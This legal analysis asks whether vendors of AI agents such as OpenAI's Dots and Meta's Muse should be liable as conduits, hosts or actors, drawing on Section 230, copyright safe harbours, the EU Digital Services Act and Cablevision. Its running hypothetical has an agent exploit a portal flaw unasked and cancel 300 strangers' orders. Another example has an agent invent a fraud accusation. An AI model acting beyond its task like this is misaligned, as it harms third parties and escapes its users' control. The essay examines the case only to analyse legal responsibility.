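# Whether AI agent vendors should be liable as intermediaries or as principals

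## How an AI agent acts and what roles its vendor could have in law

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using websites, programs and accounts. For example, it can book a flight rather than just tell a person which flights are available, as a chatbot would. The vendor is the company that offers the agent as a product and operates at least part of it. Some vendors train the underlying model themselves, and others license it from a separate developer. The user is the person or business whose instruction the agent carries out. A deployer is a business that uses an agent on its own customers, applicants or data.

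An agent's actions also affect third parties who never signed up for it, such as the shop whose checkout it operates or the company whose database it changes. They have no contract with the vendor about what the agent does. If the agent harms one of them, the user can argue that nobody asked for the harmful step, and the vendor can argue that it only served a customer. The law already has categories for companies that stand between their customers and everyone else, and who pays depends on the category. Which one suits an agent vendor depends in part on which software runs where and who can interrupt it.

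### From an instruction to its effect

A local agent sends its requests to other sites from the user's own device. The law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor describes how this works in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Suppose a user types an instruction into Comet's optional Assistant to order a box of printer paper from an online shop. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page on display and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back a command for that page, such as to press a certain button. The Assistant carries out the command, and the browser sends the shop a request, just as it would if the user had clicked the button. The shop returns a new page, and the cycle repeats until the order goes through, without Perplexity's servers ever contacting the shop.

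A cloud agent goes through the same cycle on a computer that the vendor runs, usually a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a larger server). The browser and the saved logins are on that machine. Once the user's instruction reaches the vendor, every later step happens on the vendor's equipment, including sending the request to the shop, even if the user's phone is off.

| Step | Who chooses | Who executes | Who could stop it |
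|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the task | User | User | User; vendor, by refusing the task |
| Capturing the page | Vendor, through the design of the software | Local: user's device. Cloud: vendor's computer | Local: user, by closing the browser. Cloud: vendor; user, through whatever controls the vendor offers |
| Picking the next click | The model, within limits set by vendor and developer | Typically the vendor's servers, in both designs | Vendor, by filtering commands |
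| Sending the request | Nobody afresh: the request follows from the click | Local: user's browser. Cloud: browser on the vendor's computer | Vendor; user, if watching or if the agent asks first |
| Changing the order book | Shop, through its rules on who may do what | Shop's server | Shop, by rejecting the request |

Moving from a local to a cloud design changes who executes the action but not who chooses it. Perplexity's servers choose which button to click even though they never connect to the shop's site. A legal rule that depends on which machine sent the request will therefore treat the two designs differently, while a rule that depends on who selected the action will mostly treat them alike. In August 2026 a US appeals court relied on which machine sent the request in Amazon v. Perplexity, a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

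The user's power to stop the agent also depends on where it runs. Users can close the window on an agent they are watching in a local browser, but if a cloud agent works overnight, they depend on the vendor to have built in a pause at the right place.

### Where Dots and Muse run, and in whose name

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse both came out in September 2026, and both are mainly cloud agents. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each dot works from its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to check on the work. Plugins connect each dot to more than 4,000 apps. With permission, a dot can also work directly on its owner's laptop, so one product can combine the two designs.

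ChatGPT also works in both ways. OpenAI's *using your computer and browser* describes an extension that lets ChatGPT work in the user's regular Chrome browser, on sites where the user has already signed in. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own cookies and logins and continues working after the user shuts the computer. A user may hardly notice which browser handled a task, but the vendor's legal position could differ between the two under a rule based on architecture.

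*Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) likens Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can control the user's email and calendar on command. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), this computer stores the credentials for every service the user connects, and Muse can use a password without seeing it.

These agents mostly act in the user's name. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager and that US subscribers can approve purchases through a feature called Wallet. Muse can pay with a one-time card number from Link, a wallet built by the payments company Stripe. The shop therefore sees a valid customer login coming from a data centre.

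OpenAI's Dots agents will soon have their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI has also previewed specialist agents that an employer sets up with a separate identity and credentials for a single job, such as processing invoices. An email from an agent's own address is harder to describe as simply the user's message.

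Both vendors place their own checks between the agent and the outside world. On each Muse computer, a separate program called the Sentinel must approve anything before it reaches the internet, and Muse asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. OpenAI runs a check called auto-review on actions that could touch a user's accounts or share information, and a monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. A dot with no assigned task looks for useful work by itself, but its connections to the user's apps are then read-only.

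These are the companies' accounts of how they designed their products. They include no figures on how often the checks fail, and Riley quotes OpenAI's warning that the agents "can still make mistakes." But the checks matter for liability even when they work badly. Because Meta and OpenAI have built systems that examine actions before they take effect, it is harder for either to claim that it merely carries what users send, as a telephone company does when it transmits speech without examining it.

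In September, however, Meta announced a version of Muse, due later in the year, that would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, so Meta could not read its contents. The agent would still run in Meta's cloud, but Meta would know far less about what it did there.

### Conduit, host and actor

A conduit only carries other people's messages and is generally not liable for them. The standard example is the telephone company. If a customer defrauds someone over the phone, the victim has a claim against the customer. A host stores or runs things for others, as a web-hosting company does, and typically becomes liable only once it knows of a harm and fails to act. An actor is a party that the law treats as having done the act itself, and it is fully liable.

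The limited legal exposure of conduits and hosts is called intermediary liability. It often depends on a safe harbour, a statutory protection that a company keeps as long as it meets certain conditions. The actor's liability is called principal liability.

The vendor of a cloud agent partly fits all three roles. It relays the user's requests to other sites, keeps a computer running with the user's data on it, and runs the systems that work out and perform each step. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* describes two ways to view the vendor in disputes about access to websites. The vendor could be an extension of the user, no different from the browser she already shops with, or it could be like a friend she sends to the shop, who needs his own permission to enter. A friend, unlike a browser, can also do things at the shop that she didn't ask him to do.

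A company can have different roles for different things it does. The same vendor could be a host for the documents a user saves on its cloud computer and an actor for the emails its agent composes. Classifying the particular act that caused the harm is therefore more useful than classifying the company as a whole.

The word "principal" has two legal meanings. In the phrase "principal liability", the principal is the party that acted. In the law of agency, the principal is the party for whom someone else acts, so when an estate agent acts for a seller, the seller is the principal and the estate agent is the legal agent. On that second meaning, the user of an AI agent would be the principal, and the vendor, if it had any place in the scheme, would be the user's legal agent. A federal court in California allowed a claim on roughly that basis in Mobley v. Workday, where the plaintiff argued that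 a vendor of hiring software was its customers' legal agent. Legal agents are generally liable for the wrongs they commit themselves, so a vendor could be the user's legal agent and also be liable as a principal, in the first sense, for the same act.

Technical writers add to the confusion by calling the software the agent and the person who instructs it the principal. Gabison and Xian (2025) use the words this way in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, but they point out that both sides must agree to an agency relationship, and current AI agents cannot truly agree to one. Wu cites the standard American summary of agency law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it because the program has no legal capacity to hold rights or owe obligations. Software is therefore not a legal agent, and a claim has to be brought against a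 person or company behind it.

### The basic forms of liability

Calling the vendor an actor attributes the act to the vendor. The injured party must still show that the act was a legal wrong, and how much they must prove depends on the form of liability.

Direct liability is liability for one's own wrong, and it can arise even when someone else did the immediate damage. Gabison and Xian give the American examples of negligent selection, where a company takes on a helper without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision, where it fails to monitor or control the helper reasonably. Both extend easily to a business that picks an unsuitable AI agent or fails to monitor it.

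Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong that another committed, because of the relationship between them. Usually, an employer is liable for harm that an employee caused in the course of the job, even if the employer took care to prevent it. The rule generally does not cover independent contractors. To decide whether someone is an employee or a contractor, courts look at the contract and at how much control the hiring party exercised.

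Secondary liability here means liability for knowingly helping or inducing another's wrong, though some lawyers use the term more widely to include vicarious liability. A claim of this kind requires another wrongdoer, so it fails if the user did nothing wrong and the software is not a person.

Negligence and strict liability concern the standard of conduct, whoever the defendant is. Under negligence, the injured party must show that the defendant owed it a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty and so caused the loss. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable regardless of the care it took. American law applies strict liability to many claims over defective products and usually applies negligence to services. Software has features of both products and services. Gabison and Xian expect agents to become more like services as they become more autonomous, and suggest that negligence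 combined with vicarious liability may then suit them better than product law.

The vicarious liability part of that suggestion is difficult to apply because a program cannot itself commit a wrong for which the company would be liable. A court would have to treat the software as if it were an employee, or find that the company had been careless.

### The cancelled orders

The following example tests all of these categories. A small firm asks a cloud agent to reconcile its orders with a supplier's records. The agent signs in to the supplier's customer portal with the firm's login. A permission flaw in the portal lets any customer who signs in change other customers' orders. Without being told to, the agent finds the flaw and cancels 300 orders that belong to other customers, which costs the supplier $40,000.

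If the vendor is a conduit, the supplier generally has no claim against it and must turn to the firm. The firm probably accepted terms of use when it opened its account, and the supplier could claim that a cancellation under the firm's login breached those terms. It could also claim that the firm was careless in letting an agent act on the portal. The firm would answer that it asked for a reconciliation, which mostly means comparing two lists. The vendor would have difficulty arguing that it was a conduit, because a conduit ordinarily carries a message that somebody else composed, and no one at the firm composed these cancellations.

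If the vendor is a host, the claim depends on what the vendor knew and when. Suppose the supplier notices the problem after 50 cancellations and alerts the vendor, which has time to stop the agent but lets it continue. The supplier could then seek its losses on the other 250 orders, about $33,000 if every order cost it the same, but would recover nothing from the vendor for the first 50. If an automated checker like Muse's Sentinel had examined and allowed each cancellation, the supplier could argue that the vendor knew from the start, and the vendor would reply that no person there knew. The vendor's argument would be stronger with the encrypted version of Muse that Meta announced.

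If the vendor is an actor, the supplier can seek the whole $40,000 without showing that anyone alerted the vendor. It still needs a legal ground for the claim, and each of the likely ones has a weak spot:

- In negligence, the supplier would argue that a careful vendor would have restricted or supervised the agent so that it could not cancel strangers' orders. But many American courts are reluctant to award purely financial loss in negligence to a party that has no contract with the defendant.
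- WSGR Data Advisor mentions trespass to chattels and tortious interference as possible claims against agent operators. The former covers interference with someone's property, which can include a computer system, and the latter covers deliberate disruption of someone's contracts or business relations. Both generally require intent, and here no person intended the cancellations.
- The CFAA requires intentional access without authorisation, or beyond it, and at least $5,000 in damages. The supplier's loss clears the sum easily. Intent is again the problem, as is the question whether a portal that let the agent through had denied it authorisation at all.
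- A product claim would treat the agent as defective and could avoid the question of care, provided that a court accepts software as a product and this sort of loss as one that product law covers.

The vendor and the firm can agree on which of them bears such losses, and a vendor's standard terms may well put them on the firm. That agreement determines which of the two ultimately pays, though a small firm may not have $40,000. It does not bind the supplier, which never signed it. But the supplier left the permission open, and in most US states a court could reduce a negligence award by the share of the fault that it assigns to the supplier.

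## Laws that protect conduits and hosts, and whether they cover an agent's actions

A vendor facing a claim over the 300 cancelled orders would first look for a statute that blocks the claim, then argue about fault. In the United States, the broadest candidate is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Copyright claims fall under a separate American statute, and the European Union has its own rules in the Digital Services Act. Legislators wrote all of these laws with carriers, websites and message boards in mind. Whether they cover an agent's action depends largely on how closely that action resembles a user's post.

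### How moderation made a service more liable

Section 230 grew out of two defamation cases in New York. In one, *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), a competitor of the newsletter Rumorville sued CompuServe, the online service that carried it, for defamation in federal court. A contractor managed the forum where the newsletter appeared, and CompuServe had no opportunity to read an issue before it went online. In a passage that the Digital Media Law Project quotes, the judge found that CompuServe had no more editorial control than a library, bookshop or newsstand. Such distributors are liable only if they knew or had reason to know of the defamation. CompuServe did not, so it won.

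A New York trial court reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). Someone had posted on the "Money Talk" board of Prodigy, an online service, that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont was involved in criminal fraud. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, published content guidelines, ran software that screened posts for offensive language, and let "board leaders" delete posts. It argued that nobody could check 60,000 posts a day by hand. The judge agreed with the reasoning in *Cubby* but held that Prodigy's decision to exercise editorial control made it a publisher, which can be liable for a defamatory post without knowing about it.

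The ruling exposed a service that deleted some harmful posts to more liability than one that deleted none. The judge expected the objection that services would stop moderating, and answered that customers who wanted a family service might well pay enough to cover the extra legal risk. He also found that the leader of the Money Talk board was Prodigy's legal agent, despite a contract term to the contrary, because Prodigy directed so much of what he did. A court may give just as little weight to terms of use under which a vendor's AI agent acts only for the user.

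### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 protects services that moderate content, because Congress did not want to rely on customers to pay for moderation. Its heading in the US Code is still *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under one of its two main rules, subsection (c)(2), a service is not liable for restricting access, in good faith, to material it considers objectionable. This rule could help a vendor if its filter stopped an agent from posting an abusive message and the user sued. It applies to "material", so it fits a blocked post better than a blocked payment.

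Subsection (c)(1), the better-known rule, protects a defendant when three elements are met. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out these elements and repeated them in *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019). The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information must come from another "information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can therefore be both a service and a content provider, in which case the rule protects it from claims over its users' words but not over its own.

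The early case *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) shows how far the protection goes. An unknown person posted advertisements on AOL for fake T-shirts mocking the victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number in them. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing, and at one point he received an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that once he had told AOL about the advertisements, it should at least be liable as a newsstand would be.

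In *Zeran*, the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected even liability based on notice. It reasoned that such liability would force a service to investigate every complaint quickly, and that the service would usually just delete the post. Screening posts would also increase a service's exposure, because it would learn of more problems. The ruling gave American hosts of other people's speech nearly the same protection as conduits. The court added that the person who wrote the posts remained liable, an assumption that becomes important when a machine writes them.

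Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law or federal criminal law, so it would not block a prosecution under the CFAA.

### Three things an agent might do

The three elements give different answers for different acts by the same agent.

| What the agent does | Is the vendor a covered service? | Does the claim treat it as a publisher or speaker? | Did the information come from someone else? |
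|---|---|---|---|
| Posts a review that the user wrote | Very likely | Yes | Yes, from the user |
| Writes and sends a false accusation | Very likely | Yes | Doubtful, because the model supplied the words |
| Cancels strangers' orders | Very likely | Probably not | No, unless the user asked for it |

A vendor should easily be able to show that it runs a service covered by Section 230. The definition includes any service that gives multiple users access to a server, which a cloud agent does. It also includes makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes an agent reading web pages. But the statute protects the software's maker only for other people's information. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing on Section 230, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking and digesting content, and that the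 statute would not protect what it writes.

Suppose a user writes a review accusing a plumber of theft and tells the agent to post it. If the plumber sues the vendor for defamation, the claim treats the vendor as the speaker of the user's words, so Section 230 would very probably defeat it. Under *Zeran*, the result would be the same even if the plumber had already complained to the vendor about the review.

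The answer can change if the agent edits the review. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), another Ninth Circuit case, a flat-sharing site required users to choose among set answers about the sex, sexual orientation and family status of a future flatmate, according to a summary by the EFF, a digital rights group. Housing groups argued that the questions broke anti-discrimination law. The court held that the site had helped to develop the answers and so lost its protection for them.

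Under the material contribution test from that case, a site develops content when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, according to the extract in an advisory by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008). Merely adding to the content is not enough, so correcting a user's spelling is safe. The court contrasted this with an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person did not steal an artwork. An agent that changed "he overcharged me" to "he stole from me" would make its vendor a developer of the content under this test.

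### When the agent writes the message

Now suppose the user only tells the agent to warn the plumber's other customers, and the agent writes that he was convicted of fraud, which it made up. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that a chatbot is itself the information content provider. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has also said that it does not cover what generative AI produces. An expert quoted in Fortune (2025) thought that it "almost certainly" does not, but noted that no court had settled the matter.

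In March 2026 a federal judge in California considered a closely related question in Bouck v. Meta. The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's advertising tools, including one that generates new text and images from an advertiser's material. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) describe a test in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about earning 10% a week. It returned that line along with new ones, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". The judge found it plausible that Meta had created some of the fraudulent statements itself, even though the scammers had inspired them.

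The same judge ruled for Meta on the same day in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* (2026), which involved the same kind of scam. The plaintiffs in that case complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, as Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) explains. Spreading a scammer's words still counted as publishing someone else's information. The rulings distinguish deciding who sees a message from deciding what it contains, and an agent vendor often decides what it contains.

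Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue for protection because a generative tool depends on what the user types and works the same way whether or not the user is honest. Courts have protected other neutral tools on that ground. The Katten writers say the finding that Meta could be the creator was unprecedented, and that the judge could have relied on material contribution alone. The choice between creation and material contribution affects what a plaintiff must prove. Liability for helping someone else's fraud generally requires knowledge of the fraud, but some claims against the creator of a false statement, such as false advertising under federal law, do not require intent.

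Their argument is strongest when the user asks for the lie. If the user tells the agent to accuse the plumber of fraud, the unlawful part came from the user and the model only worded it. The argument is weak for the invented conviction, because a user who wasn't asking for a lie would have received the same falsehood. A court that followed *Roommates.com* closely could protect the vendor in the first case but not the second, without deciding whether AI text in general is attributable to the company that runs the model.

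*Bouck* was a ruling on whether the case could proceed, so the judge assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. A vendor that loses Section 230 protection can still win the case, and the claims against Meta failed in June 2026 for another reason. The judge held that if Meta had made the false statements, this was in substance a securities case, and a federal statute bars such claims under state law. Technology & Marketing Law Blog points out that the plaintiffs lost because of the same argument that had got them past Section 230. In July another judge in the same district found similar claims against Meta barred for the same reason.

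The March ruling also rejected Meta's argument that, because software had reviewed the advertisements, it did not know what they said. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not claim ignorance as a result. A vendor with an automated checker like Muse's Sentinel would face the same reply. However, the advertisements in *Bouck* were absurd at a glance, whereas a cancelled order in a supplier's portal looks like any other. Technology & Marketing Law Blog also criticises the judge for dealing so briefly with when a machine's screening counts as a company's knowledge.

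The judge also let the negligence claim continue although the victims, like the supplier, had lost only money. The Volokh Conspiracy questions that decision because California's highest court has applied the bar on negligence claims for purely financial losses to parties who had no contract with each other.

More rulings on AI output may follow. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had turned photographs of them into sexual images. The case could test Section 230, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026). Even if users requested such images, the model would have generated them.

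### When the agent does something other than speak

The cancelled orders raise a different difficulty because the supplier's complaint is not about published content. The most useful case here is *HomeAway*, which concerned a Santa Monica law that prohibited booking platforms from completing bookings for unlicensed short-term rentals. Airbnb and HomeAway argued that the law treated them as publishers by forcing them to monitor the listings that property owners wrote.

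The Ninth Circuit looked at what the duty required and found that the platforms could comply by checking each incoming booking request against the city's register, without reviewing any listings. It accepted that they might delete unbookable listings for business reasons, but the ordinance did not require them to. The fact that the bookings would not have existed without the owners' listings was not enough to protect the platforms. The court feared that holding otherwise could create "a lawless no-man's-land on the Internet."

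A duty not to cancel strangers' orders has even less to do with publishing. The vendor could reply that each cancellation is information sent over the internet and that the supplier objects to its content, but on that reading Section 230 could cover almost any act performed with a computer, including a fraudulent bank transfer. The vendor would also have to identify someone else who provided the information, and the firm asked only for a reconciliation.

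If the firm had ordered the cancellations, the information would have come from the user, but the claim would still concern a transaction. Section 230 would probably not apply, and the vendor would need an ordinary defence, such as having had no reason to suspect its customer. The agent's autonomy therefore matters less to Section 230 than one might expect. However, *HomeAway* concerned a city's rule about transactions, and a court could treat a negligence claim differently if the vendor could meet its duty of care only by reviewing what users write.

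The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach to product design in Lemmon v. Snap (2021). Three young men died in a high-speed car crash, and the parents of two of them sued the maker of Snapchat. The app had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and the parents alleged that it encouraged young people to drive at over 100 miles an hour. The court allowed the case to proceed because the parents were suing Snap as a product designer rather than a publisher. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* describes a ruling that likewise refused Meta Section 230 protection from claims about Instagram's design features. An injured party could bring the same kind of claim over an agent with poor safeguards.

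Even where Section 230 applies, it has become less useful for ending a case early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in California v. Meta that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it the protection. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will now have to fight long and costly lawsuits before they can appeal. Most agent vendors would have an uncertain claim to protection, so they should expect to pay for much of the litigation before an appeals court considers that claim.

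### Notice and takedown for copyright

Section 230 does not apply to copyright claims, so a vendor whose agent copies a photograph needs another defence. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 provides safe harbours for transmitting, caching, hosting and linking to infringing material. They mainly protect against claims for money.

The hosting safe harbour works by notice and takedown. The copyright owner sends a notice identifying the work and the infringing copy to the contact the host has registered with the US Copyright Office, and the host must remove the copy promptly. If the user objects with a counter-notice, the host restores the material in 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court. A host can lose protection without any notice if it knew of the infringement, or of facts that made it obvious, and did nothing, or if it profited directly from infringement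 it had the right and ability to control. It must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, but it has no general duty to look for infringement.

The statute's safe harbours suit a vendor whose user stores a pirated film on the agent's cloud computer, because one of them protects storage "at the direction of a user". They do not suit a vendor whose agent is asked by a shopkeeper to improve a web page and picks a photographer's picture from another site. The safe harbour for transmission requires that someone other than the service start the transmission and that the service not select the material, but here the vendor's own system selected the picture. The vendor could argue that the shopkeeper directed everything by setting the task, but then almost nothing an agent did would count as the vendor's selection.

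Notice and takedown also works only if the harmful thing stays in place until somebody removes it. The vendor cannot retrieve a delivered email or a cleared payment. The supplier might notice in time to save some of its orders, but many agents finish their work before anyone can complain.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers most kinds of illegal content in one set of rules. Its exemptions correspond closely to the categories of conduit and host:

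- Article 4 protects a conduit that does not initiate a transmission, select its receiver, or select or modify the information in it.
- Article 5 protects caching, which means keeping temporary copies only to make later delivery more efficient.
- Article 6 protects a host that does not know of illegal activity or content, or that acts promptly once it knows. For damages claims, a host also loses protection if it ignored facts that made the illegality apparent.
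- Article 7 provides that a service does not lose these exemptions merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with care.
- Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor.

Article 7 deals with the problem that *Stratton Oakmont* created. Under it, Meta would not lose a hosting exemption just because its Sentinel program examines what Muse sends. But the article does not make a service a host if it wasn't one already, and what Meta learns from Sentinel's checks can still trigger the duty to act under Article 6.

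If a user gives an agent a finished letter and an address, the vendor can argue that Article 4 protects it. If the user asks the agent to find journalists who might be interested and write to them, the agent chooses the receivers and composes the information, either of which defeats the argument. Article 6 would cover the files the user keeps on the agent's computer, but not obviously what the agent does next, because it applies to information that a customer provides and the host stores.

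The EU Court of Justice distinguished neutral from active services under the older e-Commerce Directive, from which the Digital Services Act took most of these rules. In Google France (2010), the fashion house Louis Vuitton objected that sellers of imitations could buy its trade marks as keywords for search advertisements. The court held that Google could rely on the hosting exemption if its role was "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it neither knew nor controlled what it stored. Google's role did not become active because it charged for the service, but it might if Google helped to write the advertisements or choose the keywords.

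In L'Oréal v. eBay (2011), the court held that eBay did not take an active role merely by storing offers and setting its terms of service. But if it helped sellers by optimising how their offers looked or by promoting them, its role was active and it could not rely on the exemption from liability for those offers. The court was more lenient about automation in a 2021 case about YouTube, holding that automatic indexing and recommendations did not by themselves give YouTube the knowledge that would remove its protection.

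An agent is not passive, though it works automatically. No employee of the vendor knows what the agent has written, which helps the vendor under the YouTube ruling. But the court in *Google France* singled out drafting a message as relevant to whether a service is passive, and agents draft messages routinely. Under the preamble to the Digital Services Act, the liability protections also don't cover information that the service itself provides. A European court would probably treat an agent's own messages as the vendor's active contribution, although the encrypted version of Muse would complicate the matter.

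In December 2025 the Court of Justice narrowed the hosting exemption in another way. An unidentified person had placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

The court held that Russmedia was jointly responsible with the advertiser for processing the woman's personal data, because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and helped determine how they appeared. Under EU data protection law, it therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person concerned or had that person's explicit consent or another legal ground. The hosting exemption was no defence to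 these duties, although removing an advertisement within an hour would ordinarily be fast enough for a host.

*Russmedia* matters for agent vendors because agents constantly handle other people's personal data. An agent that posts a colleague's medical details could expose its vendor to a data protection claim if the vendor helped decide why and how the agent used them. In that case, the vendor's status as a host would not protect it. Vendors will often argue that they only process data on the user's instructions, which will be more convincing for a document the user uploaded than for one the agent found by itself.

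### Should agents have a safe harbour of their own?

Existing law therefore leaves most of an agent's own acts unprotected. Advocates of a new safe harbour could borrow much of the reasoning in *Zeran*. Prodigy could not read 60,000 messages a day by hand, and a popular agent takes far more steps than that. The vendor also cannot see the dealings between user and supplier that determine whether a particular cancellation is wrongful. A vendor liable for every mistake might refuse whole categories of useful work, including things that users are entitled to do for themselves. The user chose the task and benefits from it, so it is somewhat fair to make the injured party seek compensation from the user. Legislators could also make the safe harbour depend on conditions such as keeping logs, asking before irreversible steps, and stopping an agent promptly after a complaint.

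The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 as *S. 2081* (2025), would give AI developers conditional immunity from civil liability for their products' errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer must publish a model specification and a model card that describes the system's training data, testing and limitations. It may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gives written reasons. It must also tell professionals about known ways the product fails. It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, or it loses immunity for later harm that the missed update causes. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

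The bill relies on a professional to stand between the AI and the person it might harm. A doctor or accountant can read the documentation, check the output and answer to the client for the result. Few people who ask an agent to reconcile some orders can do the same. Even an accountant using a cloud agent would be too late to check an action it had already taken. The bill's main clause depends on how the professional used the product and does not limit the immunity to claims by clients. A developer might therefore invoke the immunity against a stranger such as the supplier, who had no say in the choice of accountant or software.

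Other members of Congress want to move in the opposite direction. A 2023 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have excluded generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it, according to Fortune. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports on a hearing where Hawley proposed making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm went further and urged strict liability for AI developers. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced legislation on hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

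The best argument against a safe harbour is that the existing ones protect companies from liability for other people's information, not for acts the companies execute themselves. This is partly a point about wording, since all three statutes cover material that comes from a user or another third party. Congress could change the wording, but it would be harder to replace the assumption in *Zeran* that somebody else remains liable. Zeran could in principle have sued whoever posted the advertisements. Nobody at the small firm decided to cancel the supplier's orders, and if the vendor were immune and the firm had taken reasonable care, the supplier might have no one to sue. California has already ruled out one defence that could lead to that outcome. Since January 2026, as Frankfurt Kurnit explains, companies that develop, modify or use an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that it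 caused the harm autonomously.

The concern for free expression is weaker too. The court in *Zeran* worried that services would delete lawful speech to avoid liability. If a vendor blocks too many cancellations, users lose convenience but can generally still cancel orders themselves. The court in *HomeAway* treated booking transactions as conduct, not speech, when it rejected the platforms' free-speech claim. But many agents also send messages, and the concern about deleting lawful speech still partly applies to those agents.

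The argument from scale is harder to dismiss. Vendors such as Meta already use software to check each outgoing action, so they can inspect a volume that Prodigy's staff could not. But software recognises unusual actions more easily than unlawful ones. This limitation supports a duty to take reasonable precautions more than it supports liability for every error, and negligence law can already make that distinction without a safe harbour.

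A narrower statute could protect a vendor when its agent faithfully carries out a specific instruction and nothing about the task looks suspicious. The law would then treat the user as the one who decided on the act, as Section 230 treats the author of a post. Vendors would have a reason to record users' instructions, and courts would have to decide how specific an instruction must be. For example, "cancel order 4417" would qualify, but "reconcile these orders" would not protect the vendor if the agent cancelled someone else's order.

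## Cablevision and Aereo: who acts when a company's machines obey a customer

American copyright law already has a rule that can treat the customer as the one who acted when a company's machine carries out the customer's command. Courts needed this rule because copyright infringement carries strict liability. If owning the machine were enough to make a company liable, an internet provider would infringe whenever a customer sent a pirated song through its equipment.

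Under the volitional-conduct rule, the direct infringer is the party whose conduct causes the copy, and owning or running the machine is not enough. The rule comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which a customer posted a copyrighted work online and an internet provider's computers reproduced it automatically. A federal court in California refused to hold the provider directly liable without "some element of volition or causation". Courts mostly treat "volition" as a question of whose conduct was the immediate cause, not of anyone's state of mind. A direct infringer is an actor in the sense used here, and anyone else involved faces at most secondary liability, which is harder to prove.

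### The remote video recorder

In March 2006 the cable television company Cablevision announced a video recorder that customers would control from home but that would sit in Cablevision's own facility. It worked in four steps:

1. Cablevision split its stream of television data in two. One half went to customers' televisions as usual, and the other went to the recording system.
2. A server held a tenth of a second of each channel at a time and checked whether any customer had asked to record the programme.
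3. If a customer had, the server copied the programme to a part of a hard disk reserved for that customer.
4. The customer later picked the recording from a list on the television, and the system played it back.

Film studios and television networks sued Cablevision, alleging only direct infringement. Cablevision waived any fair use defence, so much of the case depended on who made the copies on the hard disks. The trial judge decided that Cablevision did, because it owned and maintained the equipment, chose which channels customers could record, and had a continuing relationship with those customers.

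The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed that decision in *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008), usually known as *Cablevision*. It identified two volitional acts: Cablevision designed, housed and maintained a system that existed only to make copies, and the customer ordered that system to copy a specific programme. The person who presses the button on an ordinary video recorder makes the recording, whoever built or owns the machine, and the court saw no good reason to treat Cablevision's customers differently.

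The trial judge had compared Cablevision to a copy shop whose staff make course packs from a professor's materials, which infringes directly. The Second Circuit disagreed because a copy shop employee chooses to operate the copier after receiving a request, whereas Cablevision's system obeyed commands automatically. The court therefore considered Cablevision more like a shop that charges customers to use a photocopier themselves. Cablevision was closer to the copying than such a shop because it chose the channels, but it did not control which programmes they showed.

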